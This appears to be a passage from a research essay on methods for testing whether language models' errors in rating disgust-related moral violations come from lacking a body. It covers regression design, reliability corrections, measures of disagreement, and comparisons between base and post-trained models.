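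Participants would also mark on an outline of a body where they feel their reaction. According to *A Tripartite Framework for Understanding the Embodied Mind* (2025), a review of research with such outlines, these marks can reflect changes in the body, urges to act, or metaphors from language and culture. English speakers might mark the stomach partly because of the phrase "turns my stomach", which a model can also learn. Researchers could therefore also record some participants' stomach rhythms with electrodes. If models make errors because they lack a body, the errors should be largest for acts that disturb those rhythms, not just for acts that people call disgusting.

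Researchers would ask the models two questions about each scenario, in separate conversations: how wrong the average person in a given country would consider the act, and how wrong the act is. Post-training that discourages condemnation should mainly affect the second answer. Lacking a body could affect both, but the first answer better measures how well the model represents people's moral intuitions.

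Researchers should word each question in several ways, run the rating scale in both directions, and repeat the test on different days. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* handled refusals by sending a standard follow-up that asked the model to choose an option. This avoids missing answers, but the models then answer the most sensitive questions under a different prompt, so researchers should report the results both with and without those answers.

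All this gives researchers many ways to analyse the data, and they could easily settle on one that produces the result they expect. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes research in which small changes to a prompt's format greatly changed how well models matched people. Researchers should therefore choose the wordings and the analysis before they see any results.

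### From ratings to an error

As in earlier comparisons, the error for each scenario is the model's average rating minus people's, so a negative error means that the model is too lenient. Kirgis averaged such errors for each moral foundation and company. But psychologists had not written the stories he used to vary physical filth separately from purity, so his averages can't show how much each contributes. With the new scenarios, a regression can estimate how much each feature contributes to the error:

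error = a + b × body + c × purity + d × (body × purity) + e × harm + f × religion + remainder

Body and purity are 1 when a scenario has the feature and 0 when it doesn't. Researchers can code harm and religion the same way, or use people's ratings of how harmful each act is. The extra error that comes with bodily content is b + d for purity violations and b for other wrongs.

The analysis should also account for similarities between versions of the same story and for some people being stricter than others. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) does something similar for a survey of 132 people, using a separate baseline for each participant and each scenario.

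The table shows an invented example on a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

| Type of act | People | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity, bodily | 3.6 | 2.9 | -0.7 |
| Purity, not bodily | 3.0 | 2.4 | -0.6 |
| Severe harm, not bodily | 3.6 | 3.3 | -0.3 |
| Moderate harm, not bodily | 3.0 | 2.8 | -0.2 |

The model's error in the first row is -0.7, but only -0.1 of that is specific to bodily content, because the model is nearly as lenient about purity violations without bodily content. Looking only at the first row could therefore lead someone to blame the whole error on the missing body.

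Even that difference may be due to severity, since people condemn the bodily acts more strongly and this model underrates severe acts more than moderate ones. The last two rows show the same difference of -0.1 between severe and moderate harms, neither of which involves bodily content. After adjusting for severity, no difference is left to attribute to the lack of a body.

The regression can adjust for severity by including people's average rating of each act. But that rating is also used to calculate the model's error, so an act that happened to get unusually harsh ratings would seem both more severe and more underrated by the model. Researchers can avoid this by using ratings from half of the participants to calculate the errors and ratings from the other half to measure severity.

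The estimated difference of -0.1 is also uncertain. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each type and we treat the scenarios as independent, 160 scenarios of each type would give a 95% confidence interval from about -0.21 to 0.01.

### Noisy ratings and hidden disagreement

A model may correlate less well with people on purity just because people's average ratings of purity violations are less reliable. To measure reliability, researchers can split the raters of each scenario into two random halves and correlate the halves' averages. If this correlation is r, the reliability of the full group's averages is 2r ÷ (1 + r), because averages from more people are more stable. The standard correction is then:

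corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of people's averages × reliability of the model's averages)

The next example is also invented, and it assumes that the model's averages are perfectly reliable because researchers can repeat each question many times.

| | Correlation between halves | Reliability | Observed correlation with model | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
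| Purity violations | .47 | .64 | .60 | .75 |
| Other wrongs | .68 | .81 | .72 | .80 |

The gap between purity and other wrongs shrinks from .12 to .05. The example also shows that a model can correlate with one group's ratings more strongly than a second group of people would. Two groups as large as this one would correlate at .64 on purity, but a model that predicted people's true average exactly would correlate with one group's ratings at .80, the square root of .64. The correction doesn't apply to the average errors in the previous table, because random noise makes those less certain but doesn't make a model look lenient.

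Researchers should compare the spread of answers as well as the average. If half of a community rates an act 0 and the other half rates it 4, the average is 2. A model that predicts everyone would choose 2 gets the average right but misses the disagreement. The spread ratio, which divides the model's spread by people's, shows this because it is zero. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the model's answers would have to move to match people's, which is 2 points in this example.

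Asking a model what percentage of people would choose each answer is a better way to measure how much disagreement it predicts among people than asking it the same question repeatedly. In Schröder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 rated the story about eating pizza off a corpse ten times and gave the same rating every time, whereas people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.81. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o for percentages on the question about wife-beating and drew answers from them, the answers varied again. The share of individual people's answers that the model matched fell by 12 percentage points, but that matters little if the aim is to describe a population.

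### Comparisons that bear on the cause

One could compare a model's judgments of bodily acts before and after post-training. If errors appear only after post-training, lacking a body didn't cause them, because the model had no body before either. If they were already there, the cause could be either the training text or the lack of a body.

Comparing a model's post-trained version with its original can fail for practical reasons. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports this comparison for Google's Gemma 4 12B. The post-trained version's ratings of reference texts that should have received clearly different ratings were 2.3 to 2.7 points apart, but the original's were only about 0.5 points apart, so the comparison was uninformative. Researchers could instead ask both versions which of two acts is worse, listing each act first equally often. They could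 also follow Bhatia and colleagues and post-train copies of one model differently, for instance on examples that do or don't discourage judging other people's private lives.

Researchers could compare two models that differ only in whether they learned from images. If images reduced errors on bodily acts more than other errors, seeing such things would matter. If images made no difference, smell and nausea could still matter, since photographs don't contain them. The existing evidence is slight. In the study by Almeida and colleagues, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which had learned from images as well as text, both gave purity less weight than people did. Llama 2, which had learned only from text, was the only model whose purity score was not significantly lower than people's, but it gave just 23 usable sets of answers out of 100, and the models differed in many other ways.

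Models rate words well, but they name feelings much less often than people do when listing what a word brings to mind. A similar test could ask people and models to explain what, if anything, is wrong with an act. This is worth doing because the models in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) gave verdicts like people's but attributed different motives to the people in the stories.

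Researchers can also count how often a model's advice favours purity. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) does this with dilemmas such as what to do about a family friend who smells because she refuses to shower. A model that seldom mentions disgust may still represent it. Models probably don't have trouble recognising purity, since those tested in *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) identified it in texts with 84% accuracy, about as well as care (85%) and better than fairness (80%).

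Comparing people who lack a bodily signal with people who have it is the only one of the four comparisons in which the body itself differs. Researchers could ask people born without a sense of smell to rate the same scenarios, then subtract the average ratings of similar people who can smell. If the people without smell were lenient about the same acts as models, that would be good evidence that smell contributes something both groups lack. If their ratings were normal, a missing sense of smell could not explain the models' errors, although a lack of nausea still might.

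### What would refute the bodily explanation?

The bodily explanation predicts that b + d will be negative after controlling for severity, harm, religion and strangeness. For this prediction to be testable, researchers should decide in advance which effects are too small to matter. If they chose 0.2 points as the threshold, and the whole confidence interval lay between -0.2 and 0.2 for a range of models, the explanation would have failed as an account of the errors in ratings. The interval in the invented example, from -0.21 to 0.01, is slightly too wide to meet this standard for failure. Twice as many scenarios would narrow it to between about -0.18 and -0.02, which would meet the standard.

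A single model could refute the stronger claim that accurate ratings require a body. It would have to rate new bodily acts as accurately as other acts of the same severity, without having seen people's ratings of those acts in training. The worse performance of other models would then need an explanation other than lacking a body.

A clearly negative result for b + d would support the bodily explanation, especially if it appeared before post-training, in every country and most strongly for acts that disturb people's stomach rhythms. It would not show whether a model needs a body or only better descriptions of what bodies feel. Researchers could test this by training a copy of the model on detailed accounts of nausea and revulsion that contain no moral verdicts. If its errors on new bodily acts then disappeared, such descriptions could supply what the model had been missing.
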